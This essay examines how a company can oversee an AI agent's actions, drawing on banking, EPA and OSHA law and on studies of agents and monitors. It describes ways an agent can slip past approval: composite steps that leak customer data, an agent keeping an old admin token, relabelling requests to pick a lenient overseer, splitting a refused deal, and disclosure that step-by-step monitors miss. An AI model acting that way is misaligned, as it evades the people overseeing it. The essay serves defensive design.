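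In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) examine who can cause an action rather than who is permitted to take it. They group components under common control into *trust domains*, which are different from an overseer's domain. A group *X* of trust domains has *execution authority* over action *a* if it can bring about *a* without needing a decision from anyone outside *X*. The group is *minimal* if no smaller subset of it could do the same.

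They also distinguish nine kinds of power: proposing, authorising, approving, commanding, deciding under a policy, changing the policy, vetoing, executing, and controlling the evidence of what happened. Their main rule is to classify a power by its effects and ignore its label. For example, an office has no veto if nobody downstream acts on its refusals, even if its job description includes one.

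Suppose giving the supplier access to customer records normally requires the agent, finance and a security administrator. These three form a minimal group. But if the agent still holds an old administrator token, it can open the records by itself. The agent alone is then a minimal group, and the group of three no longer is, because the agent doesn't need the other two. The privacy office isn't in the minimal group in either case, so it can't block access by refusing, even if a record in Shariff's format lists it as the office that must approve. An overseer can reliably block an action only if every minimal group includes that overseer.

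An exceptional route to an action can require fewer trust domains than the ordinary route. Wu and colleagues, who work for the security company Havenlon, applied the method to a model of the company's own protocol. The ordinary route to the protected action needed five trust domains, but a route that replaced a certificate needed only three. The method can't guarantee that an analyst has found every route, and the result describes the protocol on paper, not a deployed system.

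A company could usefully compare the two kinds of account. If someone has the right to refuse an action but others can carry it out without them, either the permissions or the policy needs to change. Neither kind deals fully with a task made of several steps. Wu and colleagues recommend modelling each consequential step separately. An analyst can also list the steps' combined effect as a separate action, but only if they have thought of it.

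### When every step has an approval

A *composite action* is a series of steps whose joint effect differs from the effect of any single step. Suppose the purchasing agent decides to seek a better price from a supplier by showing it how well its products are selling.

1. The agent reads the company's sales records. Security approves, because the agent has valid access to the database.
2. It summarises the records by town and product. Privacy approves, because the summary contains no names and, as far as the request shows, is for internal use.
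3. It emails the summary to the supplier. Finance approves, because writing to suppliers about prices is ordinary purchasing work.

Each decision is reasonable given what the overseer saw. But some towns have only one customer, so the supplier can now work out what that person bought. The privacy overseer judged an internal summary and the finance overseer judged an email about prices, but nobody judged the release of customer data to an outsider.

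If the steps are *s₁*, *s₂* and *s₃*, and the whole series is *c*, then *J(s₁)* = {security}, *J(s₂)* = {privacy} and *J(s₃)* = {finance}, but *J(c)* = ∅. The company has partitioned the individual steps but still has a gap. It can't close such gaps by assigning every possible series in advance, because even with only 20 kinds of step, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different series of five.

A company can write a rule about the data an agent handles. For example, the privacy team could make the decision whenever information from customer records is about to leave the company, regardless of what the agent has done to it. Software can enforce this rule by labeling the records and copying the label to anything the agent derives from them. This would cause some false alarms, since the label would also stop a summary too general to reveal anything about anyone.

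Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a similar safeguard on an agent that handled a user's calendar. The user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure, and each action passed its own check. With no further guard, an agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the total limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose made little or no difference, leaving 20 violations. With a guard that tracked cumulative disclosure, there were no violations, and none of the harmless control runs were blocked. An agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

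The successful guard depended on a limit someone had set beforehand and on a view of the whole task. In the sales example, one overseer must follow the data through all three steps, including the two that belong to other offices.

Some effects don't appear even in a complete record of one task. In another example from Pandey and colleagues, an assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers 10 o'clock if the busy period is an ordinary meeting and 11 if it is a confidential interview. Both times are free, so each offer looks fine on its own. Only a comparison of the two runs shows that the confidential reason influenced the offer.

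Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which looks at one run at a time can't detect this kind of violation without also raising false alarms. The rule concerns a difference between runs, so any single run complies with it, and flagging a compliant run is a false alarm. In their experiment, eight of nine language models never blocked such a run when they judged it step by step, and the ninth did so about as rarely as it blocked harmless steps. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged all 30 cases and one flagged 17.

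This is a good reason to add a functional office to a division by subject. An office that reviews logs across many tasks can make comparisons that someone approving a single request can't. The company can also prevent the problem by never showing the assistant the reason for a busy period, but the assistant then loses any legitimate use of that information.

### How sorting errors add up

Even if every step had an obvious owner, classification would sometimes fail. Suppose a company sorts each step correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent. The chance that a task of *n* steps contains at least one misrouted step is

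1 − *pⁿ*.

With *p* = 0.97 and *n* = 5, the chance of missorting at least one step is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. It rises to 46% for a task of 20 steps and 78% for 50. To keep it at 1% for 20-step tasks, the company would need to sort about 99.95% of steps correctly. The 97% is only an illustration, but a rate that sounds high for one step can still leave errors in many tasks.

Real errors probably aren't independent. If the agent misunderstands a deal at the start, it may misdescribe every later step in the same way. The misrouted steps would then cluster in fewer tasks, but the same wrong overseer might approve every step of an affected task. If a task has five steps and each is routed correctly 97% of the time, the share of affected tasks must lie between 3%, if all the errors coincide, and 15%, if no two occur in the same task.

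The harm also depends on what the wrong overseer does. If finance receives a privacy question, sending it back takes a few minutes, but if finance approves it, the company may lose control of its customer data. If overseers recognise and return two-thirds of misrouted requests, the chance of an uncaught error falls to 1% per step, and the share of five-step tasks with such an error falls from 14% to about 5%. Making requests easy to send back could therefore help as much as a much better classifier, provided each request contains enough facts for the overseer to notice the mistake.

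These calculations treat errors as accidents. They are too optimistic if the party describing the action has something to gain from a particular answer.

### Banks that chose their regulator

American banks could choose their main regulator by choosing a charter, the legal licence under which a bank operates. Before 2010, a national bank answered mainly to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), while a federal savings bank, or thrift, answered to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

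Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, used this choice when it announced plans to turn its national bank into a thrift. One reason it gave was that having a single primary regulator would better position it to grow, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*. The OTS approved the conversion, and the bank was due to start operating as a thrift on 12 March 2007, with the OTS regulating both the bank and its parent company. Countrywide's chairman, Angelo Mozilo, said the change aligned supervision with the company's "strategic objectives", according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*.

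The economist Dean Baker wrote in *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping* that Countrywide switched regulators to get less scrutiny of its lending. HousingWire, summarising a report in *Financial Week*, noted that the OTS had less stringent capital requirements than Countrywide's previous regulators. Countrywide changed which agency judged its loans by changing its own legal category, and didn't have to misreport any of them.

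The regulators had a motive to allow such moves because their funding came from fees paid by the banks they supervised. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction*, a 2009 report from a consumer group, argued that the OTS and the OCC were reluctant to take action that might lead a bank to switch charters. In 2004 the OCC exempted national banks from state lending laws, including laws against predatory loans. According to *Senate Report 111-176*, the Comptroller acknowledged that one reason was to attract more charters, which help to fund the OCC.

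The choice of regulator can explain only part of the bad lending before the financial crisis. The same Senate report cites figures showing that banks, their subsidiaries and their affiliates made 48% of higher-priced loans in 2005, while other lenders made the rest.

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which merged the OTS into the OCC and, in section 612, restricted charter changes by troubled banks. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains that a bank generally can't convert while it is under a significant enforcement action. One condition for an exception is that the regulator that took the action doesn't object. A bank that applies to convert must also send the application to both its current and its prospective federal regulator. Other banks may still choose the state or federal charter that best suits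 their business, according to OCC guidance (2012).

Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that banks could choose their regulators because each regulator's authority was distinct, whereas Congress had blamed overlapping authority. A bank could escape one regulator because moving to another ended the first one's responsibility. If two regulators had both been responsible, changing category would have helped the bank much less. Camacho and Glicksman suggest that more overlap might have worked better than the coordination Congress required.

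Their argument counts against a strict partition of an AI agent's actions, in which exactly one overseer is responsible for each description of an action. Under such a partition, changing the description removes the previous overseer completely. Clear boundaries make the partition easy to administer, but they also increase the benefit of choosing a convenient label.

A recent case tested section 612. In August 2024 the Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking issued a cease-and-desist order against United Texas Bank, and in November 2025 the bank applied to become a national bank under the OCC. Regulators had approved only a few exceptions since 2010, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, but the Federal Reserve (2026) decided not to object. Michael Barr (2026), one of its governors, disagreed in *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank*, because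 the order concerned serious problems with the bank's anti-money-laundering controls and he saw no compelling reason for an exception. The bank converted, and the Federal Reserve ended its enforcement action in September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed ends enforcement action against United Texas Bank*). So the law gave the first regulator a say in whether the bank could leave, but didn't guarantee that the regulator would object.

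Healthy banks can still choose their regulator by changing charters. Kline (2026) reports in *Why some California-licensed banks may seek federal charters* that some California banks were considering a federal charter that year because of rising state fees and fear of a tougher state regulator.

### Letting an agent describe its own action

The part of the banking story about regulators competing for income mostly doesn't apply inside a company, because an AI agent doesn't fund its overseers. Finance may still welcome a deal that saves it money. The part about the supervised party choosing its category applies more directly. If developers train an agent to finish tasks, and its overseers approve requests labelled "price reduction" more often than requests labelled "data access", training could favour the first label without anyone intending it. Although this is a plausible risk rather than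 a documented pattern, an agent can change a label far more easily than a bank can change its charter, because relabelling takes only a few words and doesn't require a published application.

Letting the agent's description of its action add overseers but never remove them is safer than ignoring the description, because the gateway's record may not show why the agent is sending a message. If *R(g)* is the set of overseers that follows from the gateway's record and *R(d)* the set that follows from the agent's description, the request goes to *R(g)* ∪ *R(d)*, everyone in either set. For Action 1, the agent may call the deal a price reduction, which brings in finance. If the gateway detects that the deal opens customer records, security and privacy also receive the request. The drawback is that there are more requests and more cases in which several overseers have to agree.

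Section 612 suggests a further rule for refusals. If privacy refuses the deal, the agent shouldn't be able to split it into a discount and a "technical integration" and submit the integration to security alone. Any later request involving the same supplier and records should go to privacy too, with the earlier refusal attached. As with the banks, privacy could agree to let another office take over, but the agent couldn't make that choice itself by rewording the request.

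Both rules depend on what the gateway can detect. If the access to customer records appears only in a clause of the supplier's contract, the gateway may register only a message and a lower price. Someone would have to compare a sample of the agent's descriptions with the signed contracts and later permission changes, and that person should not benefit from the discount.

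## Actions that fall in no one's domain

Even if the purchasing agent describes its enrolment in the online marketplace accurately, it has nobody to ask, because the enrolment falls in none of the company's three domains. Sorting requests better can't help, since no office is the right one to receive this request.

### How gaps arise

Apart from deliberate gaps, such as the research exemption in the European Union's AI Act, actions fall in no one's domain for three main reasons: nobody foresaw the action, no single domain contains its effect, or an overseer has authority but declines to use it.

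When managers drew up the domains, they had in mind an agent that buys things and didn't foresee that it might offer its own services on the marketplace. This kind of gap is the easiest to repair once someone notices it, since the company only has to add the action to an overseer's domain.

The agent emailed a supplier a sales summary that disclosed customer data, and no domain covered that disclosure. An overseer had approved every step, so a longer list of actions wouldn't have prevented it.

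An action can go undecided even when overseers are responsible for it, if none of them approves it, refuses it or sets a rule that covers it. They may be short of staff, assume that another office is handling the matter, or want to avoid blame. A chart of domains doesn't show this gap, because the action falls within someone's domain. The agent's request then waits indefinitely, or goes through if the harness treats no response as approval.

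### The regulatory commons

The legal scholar William Buzbee explained in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) why many public bodies might all leave a problem alone. The title alludes to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture because each keeps the whole gain from an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. In Buzbee's version, public bodies share an opportunity to regulate, and the danger is that none of them takes it. Urban sprawl, which Buzbee has studied at length, illustrates the argument:

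1. Many bodies could regulate some part of the problem. Towns control building, states plan roads, and federal agencies pay for highways and limit air pollution.
2. No body's powers match the whole problem. A town that restricts building may only push it into the next town.
3. A body that acts bears the full cost of acting, including staff time, opposition from the people it regulates, and blame if the policy fails.
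4. It gets only part of the credit, because some of the benefit goes to people elsewhere and other bodies can claim a share of the success.
5. Each body therefore does better to spend its effort on problems that are plainly its own. Citizens have trouble working out whom to press, and any body they approach can point to another.

On this account, adding another office that could regulate an activity can make it less likely that any office does. Suppose that writing rules for online marketplaces would take $5,000 of one office's staff time and save the company $12,000 in expected losses. If two offices would share the benefit equally, either one would gain $6,000 by doing the work, which is more than the $5,000 it would spend. With three offices, each would gain only $4,000, so none does the work, although the company would be $7,000 better off if one did. In general, if *n* offices share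 a benefit *b* equally and the one that acts pays the whole cost *c*, an office will act alone only if *b/n* > *c*.

Inaction can occur even if credit doesn't shrink. In a game known as the volunteer's dilemma, each of *n* offices gains *v* if at least one of them acts, and any office that acts pays *c*, which is less than *v*. A single office would always act. With several, each would prefer to leave the work to another. If they decide without consulting each other, and each stays out with the same probability *q*, the game is in balance when *c* = *v* × *qⁿ*⁻¹. At that point the cost of acting equals the benefit an office would lose by waiting, multiplied by the chance that nobody else acts. The chance that nobody acts at all is then

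*qⁿ* = (*c/v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If the burden of acting is half the benefit, the chance that no office acts is 25% with two offices, 35% with three and 46% with ten. Offices can avoid the problem by agreeing on who will act, so these figures are too pessimistic for a policy that a company has weeks to write. They are more relevant to a pending action that three offices can see but have no time to discuss.

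Buzbee's theory is hard to test because public bodies also leave problems alone when voters oppose action or the case for it is weak, and outsiders can't easily tell these cases from waiting for someone else to act. The theory also seems to conflict with Gersen's suggestion that agencies with shared authority may compete for it. Both can be right, since agencies may compete for tasks that bring money or prestige and leave the rest to someone else. Approving an AI agent's requests is probably one of the tasks they would leave.

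### Agencies that disclaimed authority

Before 2007 the EPA maintained that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. When it denied a petition on the subject in 2003, it added that it would have declined even if it had the authority. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. It also rejected the agency's refusal because the reasons for it weren't grounded in science, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In 2009 the EPA formally found that the gases endanger public health and welfare, and this finding became the basis for limits on vehicle emissions.

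In February 2026 the agency withdrew the finding and repealed the limits. Its reason, given in EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), was that the best reading of the Act doesn't authorise it to regulate these emissions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that this makes the evidence on climate change legally irrelevant, and that the final rule expressly declines to make new scientific findings. A court challenge by a coalition of states was still pending on 19 November, according to Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026). The Harvard programme expects that if the courts accept the agency's reading, future administrations will be unable to regulate greenhouse gases under the Act, and states may try to do so instead.

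The FDA moved in the opposite direction on tobacco. After years of denying that it had authority, it claimed in the 1990s that it could regulate tobacco as a drug. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 2000, partly because Congress had passed several tobacco laws while the FDA was denying that it had authority. Congress gave the agency that authority in 2009. A company's security office could similarly weaken its later claim to authority over online marketplaces if it ignored them for two years while other departments signed contracts on the assumption that no one objected.

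According to the Court, the EPA had authority that it had been declining, while the FDA had been right that it had none. Before the rulings, the two cases looked the same to outsiders, because each agency denied having authority and nobody regulated. A company that tries to close a gap by first establishing whose job it was may find that question just as hard to answer.

Gersen calls this behaviour "agency under-reaching" and suggests that the agencies may have wanted autonomy more than power. An agency may prefer firm control of its existing field to a controversial new one that brings it into conflict with other agencies. Some models assume officials mainly want an easier life. Gersen concludes that nobody knows what a typical agency tries to maximise.

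### Three default rules

A default rule determines what happens to an action while no overseer has been identified. For the marketplace enrolment, the company could refuse the request, allow it and report it, or send it to a residual overseer, who is responsible for every action that no one else oversees.

If the default is to refuse, the harness blocks the enrolment and the agent carries on with its other work. The company loses whatever it might have earned, but it can usually enrol later if someone decides that the refusal was a mistake. Repeated refusals would do more harm, because much of a general-purpose agent's value comes from doing things that nobody listed. Managers who grow tired of refusals might also define a domain as "anything online", which would put these actions in someone's domain without giving anyone the time or knowledge to judge them.

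If the default is to allow and report, the agent enrols and the harness records this. This default works if the company can undo the action and someone reads the report in time. The company can leave the marketplace, but it can't take back advice its agent has already given to a stranger's agent. The report also needs a named recipient, or it too will fall in no one's domain.

If the default is a residual overseer, perhaps the chief operating officer, that person decides whether to enrol. This closes a gap in the list of domains without anyone having to foresee it. If the other overseers have domains *D₁*, *D₂* and *D₃*, the residual domain is everything in *A*, the set of possible actions, that lies outside all three. *J(a)* then always has at least one member, even though nobody can list every action in *A*.

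The default also affects which descriptions of its actions benefit an agent. If unassigned actions go ahead, an agent trained to finish tasks benefits from describing an action so that it matches no domain. If the harness refuses them, the agent benefits from describing a new kind of action as a familiar one. A residual overseer makes the first kind of evasion less rewarding, because a description that matches no domain brings a person into the decision.

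None of these rules would have stopped the disclosure of the sales records, because every step had an overseer and the default therefore never applied. The rules also don't help when an overseer with authority ignores a request, unless the company treats a request as unassigned once it has gone unanswered for a set time.

### What each default is worth

A simple calculation can show when each default is best. Suppose that an unassigned action earns the company $500 if it is harmless and loses $100,000 if it is harmful. Review by a residual overseer costs $80 in staff time and delay. The reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions and blocks 10% of harmless ones. If *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, the expected values in dollars are:

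- Refuse: 0
- Allow: 500(1 − *p*) − 100,000*p* = 500 − 100,500*p*
- Review: 0.9 × 500(1 − *p*) − 0.2 × 100,000*p* − 80 = 370 − 20,450*p*

| Chance of harm | Refuse | Allow | Review | Best default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 400 | 350 | Allow |
| 1% | 0 | −505 | 166 | Review |
| 2% | 0 | −1,510 | −39 | Refuse |

Allowing actions that fall in no one's domain is best when fewer than about 0.16% of them, or one in 600, are harmful. Refusing them is best when more than about 1.8%, or one in 55, are harmful. Between those rates, human review is best. At 2%, even a fairly good reviewer lets through enough harm to outweigh the gains, which people can easily overlook if they think of review as the cautious choice.

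For an action that nobody foresaw, *p* is a guess. Suppose the company thinks that 0.1% and 2% are equally likely. Each formula is linear in *p*, so only the average, 1.05%, matters. At that average, review is worth about $155, while allowing the action loses about $555. Review is therefore the best choice under this uncertainty, although it would be the wrong choice if the company knew which figure was correct.

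The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. If the company caps the loss at $5,000, for instance by giving the agent a prepaid account and no power to sign contracts, allowing the action is the best choice as long as the chance of harm is below about 3.2%, twenty times the earlier threshold. Companies will often find it easier to limit the loss from an unassigned action than to estimate the chance of harm.

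The figures for allowing the action assume that nobody acts on the report. If someone reads it in time to prevent half the loss, allowing the action at a 1% chance of harm costs the company about $5 on average instead of $505, though review still does better. All the amounts are invented. A small firm that couldn't survive a $100,000 loss should refuse more often than these averages suggest.

### A residual overseer in American law

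The United States has a residual overseer for workplace safety, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The Act covers employers in general, but other agencies already had powers over safety in particular industries, such as mining and transport. Section 4(b)(1), reproduced in OSHA's *Applicability of This Act*, therefore excludes working conditions over which other federal agencies "exercise statutory authority" to set or enforce safety rules. OSHA's *Extent of Coverage*, the regulation that interprets this section, states that the exclusion is meant only to avoid duplicated effort and gives no industry a general exemption.

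According to the Department of Justice's brief in a later case, *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling, Inc*, several bills from 1969 would have excluded OSHA wherever another agency "has" authority. Congress chose "exercise" instead, and a discussion on the House floor made clear that the choice was deliberate. The House also passed a version that excluded employees "with respect to whom" another agency exercised authority. The final text replaces "whom" with "which", so another agency's rule removes OSHA's authority only over a particular working condition, not over everything that happens to the worker.

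The case arose from an accident on 16 June 1997, when a gas well blew out beneath a drilling barge in Louisiana. The off-duty crew left, but the crew on duty stayed to try to regain control. About half an hour later the gas exploded, killing four workers and seriously injuring two. The Coast Guard investigated and found that supervisors had failed to recognise the danger or order an evacuation. But it had no rules on those matters for this kind of barge, which was classed as an uninspected vessel, so it passed the case to OSHA.

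OSHA cited the company, Mallard Bay Drilling, for failing to evacuate the workers promptly, prepare an emergency plan and train its staff. The company didn't dispute these failings but argued that OSHA had no authority on the barge because the Coast Guard regulated vessels. A federal appeals court agreed, reasoning that the Coast Guard's supervision of seamen exempted the whole industry.

In January 2002 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. According to the insurer Steamship Mutual, the Court found that the Coast Guard had neither regulated the conditions at issue nor asserted comprehensive authority over working conditions on uninspected vessels. IRMI's *OSHA Takes a Dip in the Sea* notes that the Coast Guard did have rules for such vessels on fire extinguishers, life preservers and emergency floating equipment, but these didn't cover a gas explosion during drilling. Mondaq's *OSH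 Law Primer, Part XVII* describes the resulting test as a hazard-by-hazard inquiry. Neither having authority nor an agreement between two agencies about who covers what is enough to displace OSHA.

In the notation for overseers, the residual overseer steps in whenever *E(a)* is empty, without first having to determine whether *J(a)* is also empty. The government argued that the Coast Guard had no power to regulate drilling hazards on such barges. Under the Court's test, OSHA would have had authority even if the Coast Guard had that power but had never used it. The test avoids the difficulty in the greenhouse gas and tobacco cases, where the answer depended on whether an inactive agency had read its own statute correctly.

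Congress gave the Coast Guard authority to regulate towing vessels as inspected vessels in 2004, but the Coast Guard began exercising it only in 2018, according to an OSHA directive (2024). If the Occupational Safety and Health Act made OSHA withdraw when another agency "has" authority, rather than when it exercises that authority, OSHA would have had to withdraw fourteen years before the full set of replacement rules applied.

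The purchasing company could adopt the same test. Suppose security's job description includes "connections with outside systems", but the security office has never considered marketplaces. Under a "has" rule, the job description alone would prevent the residual overseer from deciding on the enrolment. Under an "exercise" rule, the residual overseer decides until security approves the enrolment, refuses it or writes a policy that covers it. If security then sets rules against malicious instructions from strangers' agents, it takes over only that risk. The residual overseer still decides whether the company should accept liability for work its agent does for other firms.

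OSHA's example also suggests that a residual overseer needs a broad standard to enforce, because specific rules rarely exist for something nobody foresaw. Besides its detailed standards, OSHA can enforce a general duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. It used this duty against Mallard Bay for the late evacuation. For a company's residual overseer, the standard could be a limit on the obligations an agent may create without a person's consent.

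OSHA issued its citations after four people had died, and its authority to issue them wasn't settled until 2002. By contrast, the company's residual overseer must decide before the agent acts, so the harness must hold the action and deliver the request in time.

### Objections to a residual overseer

The most practical objection is that the residual overseer may be overloaded. If a company's agents request 2,000 approvals a day and 2% of the requests match no domain, the overseer receives 40 a day, which take ten hours to review at fifteen minutes each. A tired reviewer will miss more than 20% of harmful actions, and a long queue makes every review more expensive. The company can reduce the load by letting agents take low-loss actions and report them, and by refusing plainly dangerous ones, so that the overseer reviews only the actions in between.

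The residual overseer's workload should also fall as specialists take over particular risks. In 2019 the Department of the Interior announced that its own safety programme would cover offshore wind and other renewable energy facilities on the outer continental shelf, and OSHA accepted that it no longer had authority over safety there. But it also takes effort to work out where the residual domain ends. OSHA's directive on vessels and waterside facilities runs to some sixty pages. The Coast Guard covers a card dealer on a casino boat that regularly sails, while OSHA covers even the licensed ship's officers on a casino boat that is permanently moored. If a company allowed boundaries this intricate, its residual overseer would have little time to judge the agents' actions.

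Lack of expertise is a more serious objection, because the residual overseer by definition receives the matters nobody has prepared for. If the reviewer in the earlier calculation misses half of harmful actions instead of a fifth, review is best only when the chance of harm is between about 0.26% and 0.73%. At 1%, review loses about $135 on average, so the company should refuse. An overseer can rely on someone else's expertise, as OSHA did when it based its case on the Coast Guard's investigation of the explosion. But the Coast Guard had months to investigate. When an offer expires in an hour, an overseer who doesn't understand it and can't reach anyone who does should probably refuse it.

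The remaining objection is that other overseers will leave work to the residual one. A residual overseer solves part of Buzbee's problem, since one person can no longer pass responsibility to someone else, but it also makes it safer for everyone else to do nothing. Section 4(b)(1) has this weakness, because an agency that sets no rules leaves the work with OSHA. The fourteen-year delay over towing vessels fits the pattern but doesn't prove it, since rules for a whole class of vessel can take years to write anyway. Removing the residual overseer would put more pressure on the specialists, but nobody would be making decisions while they delayed.

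A company can discourage inaction by charging the cost of each review to the office whose work the action most resembles. It can also require an office to explain why it declines a request. In the *Mallard Bay* brief, the government argued that an agency exercises its authority if it decides, as a matter of policy, that no rule is needed. The Coast Guard had made no such decision about the barge, but the distinction would be useful in a company. The residual overseer should keep the decision if security replies that marketplaces aren't its concern. But if security says it has examined the marketplace and sees no need for limits, it has taken responsibility for that risk and can be asked to defend its judgement if something goes wrong.

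## Actions that fall in more than one domain

Three offices can claim authority over the supplier's discount, and they may give different answers. This is the opposite of the problem with the marketplace enrolment. The company has to decide whether it wants several overseers for such a deal and, if so, how to combine their answers into one decision.

### What a second reviewer adds

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review* that overlap between government offices, which people who reorganise governments often treat as waste, could make those offices reliable. The article opens with a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy.

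Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) traces the idea of redundancy to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how to build reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail. Adding spare parts is usually far cheaper than making every part perfect. The Pentagon's budgeting system under Robert McNamara took the opposite approach. Officials looked for duplicated projects, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighters, and tried to replace them with a single best design.

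The reviewer in the earlier calculation of default rules missed 20% of harmful actions and blocked 10% of harmless ones. Suppose the company adds a second reviewer with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, so an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful actions and block 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, a harmful action passes only when both miss it, so 4% of harmful actions pass (0.2 × 0.2). The pair also blocks 19% of harmless actions (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), because either reviewer can block one. If one approval is enough, 36% of harmful actions pass (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), but the pair blocks only 1% of harmless ones (0.1 × 0.1).

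| Rule | Harmful actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 36% | 1% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.8% | 27% |
| Three reviewers, any two must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |

If two reviewers must both approve an action, the company allows fewer harmful actions but blocks more acceptable ones. An aircraft's controls are redundant if any one of them is enough to land it. Oversight is redundant in the same sense if either reviewer can stop a harmful action, which requires both to approve an action before it goes ahead.

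Majority voting among three reviewers reduces both kinds of mistake. Gersen gives this as a standard reason for putting boards in charge of agencies, provided the members' errors are uncorrelated. But majority voting only makes sense when all the members can judge the same question. If the finance, security and privacy reviewers voted on the discount, the first two could outvote the privacy reviewer about customer data, which the privacy reviewer understands best.

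A second reviewer is worth the cost only if harmful actions are common enough. In the earlier example, a harmless action earned $500, a harmful one lost $100,000, and each review cost $80. If 1% of actions are harmful, one reviewer is worth $166 per action on average, and two who must both approve are worth $201. If only 0.1% are harmful, one reviewer is worth $350 and two are worth $241, because the second adds cost and blocks more harmless actions. Adding the second reviewer breaks even when about 0.8% of actions are harmful, so a company should probably reserve double approval for its riskier actions.

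### Reviewers who rely on each other

This arithmetic assumes that the first reviewer works just as hard after a second is added. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) drops that assumption. In Ting's model, a political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies will handle a task. The agencies have their own policy views and may choose how hard to work.

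Ting finds that extra agencies can help the principal when their goals differ from the principal's. They help less if even one agency has aims similar to the principal's. Several agencies may then do worse than one, because each can leave the work to the others. Extra agencies can also be unnecessary if the principal can end an agency's jurisdiction. A chief executive can easily do this to a department, which weakens the case for overlap inside a company.

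Gersen sees a similar risk in what he calls "either-or" enforcement. Under parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC and the CFTC may each enforce the other's rules. Each agency may wait for the other to bear the cost of enforcement, as in Buzbee's regulatory commons, so enforcement may not become more likely even though a second agency can act if the first declines. *Redundancy and Reliability* likewise shows that adding redundancy to a system that depends on people can make it less reliable.

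Suppose each of the company's two reviewers reads requests quickly, trusting the other to catch anything serious, and misses 45% of harmful actions. Even if both must approve an action, about 20% of harmful actions (0.45 × 0.45) pass, which is no better than with one careful reviewer. If each blocks 10% of harmless actions, the pair blocks 19% of them and costs twice as much as one reviewer. If 1% of actions are harmful, the pair is worth $38 per action, compared with $166 for the careful reviewer.

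Two reviewers can each become quite careless before they let through more harm than one careful reviewer would. If one careful reviewer misses a share *m* of harmful actions, two reviewers who each miss *q* still do better as long as *q*² < *m*. For *m* = 20%, *q* can rise to almost 45%. But once the company counts its extra costs and the good deals it loses, the pair stops being worthwhile when each reviewer misses about 27%, a fairly small increase from 20%.

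The company could have each reviewer record an answer before seeing the other's, and test both with planted harmful requests to see who had stopped reading. The Dodd-Frank Act also contains a more direct remedy for agencies that wait for each other. A majority of the council of financial regulators can require an agency to take enforcement action against certain firms that process payments and settle trades. Gersen calls this kind of arrangement "Mother-May-I" and warns that it blurs which institution is responsible for the action. A chief executive can avoid this problem by ordering an overseer to decide while leaving the overseer free to choose the answer.

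### Shared information and shared mistakes

Two careful reviewers can still make the same mistake. Suppose 10 out of every 100 harmful actions have descriptions so misleading that nobody relying on them would notice the harm. Each reviewer misses those 10 and another 10 of the remaining 90, or 20% overall. If their misses among the remaining 90 are independent, both reviewers miss all 10 misleading cases and about one of the others (90 × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 1.1). About 11% of harmful actions then pass, instead of the 4% that would pass if all their misses were independent. Adding reviewers who read the same description cannot bring the figure below 10%.

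Two reviewers can miss the same problem because they rely on the same source, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In a presentation on redundant systems, Jones (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, recommends diverse components from different manufacturers, separate subsystems, and no shared control, power or location. An AI agent's reviewers are likely to share one source, the agent's own summary of its proposed action. Instead, one reviewer could read the contract while another checks the gateway's record of the data and its recipient. If both use an AI model to screen requests, they should probably use different models.

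The finance, security and privacy reviewers are already diverse, but they look for different harms. If the privacy reviewer misses 20% of the deals that would harm customers and the finance reviewer misses 95% of them, requiring both to approve still lets 19% through. The finance reviewer may well refuse a deal for other reasons, but adds almost no protection for customer data. This division gives each risk one competent reviewer, which is valuable but isn't redundancy in Landau's sense. For a real second check on customer data, the company needs a second person who understands privacy.

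### How the EPA and OSHA share responsibility

The legal scholar Todd Aagaard examined six cases in which the EPA and OSHA managed their overlapping authority so that it produced "synergy rather than dysfunction". He concludes that some problems cut across fields of law, which gives legislatures a reason to grant several agencies authority over them. A toxic chemical, for example, can endanger both a factory's workers and its neighbours. He also concludes that agencies can use the overlap to compensate for mismatches between their statutes.

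The two agencies' rules on chemical accidents illustrate the first lesson. OSHA is responsible for protecting workers from accidents, and the EPA for protecting the public and the environment. The EPA judged that one accident-prevention programme was enough for both purposes, so it adopted OSHA's standard for certain facilities that fall under both agencies' rules (EPA 2013). The EPA also replaced its own provisions on training at hazardous-waste sites with a reference to OSHA's, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

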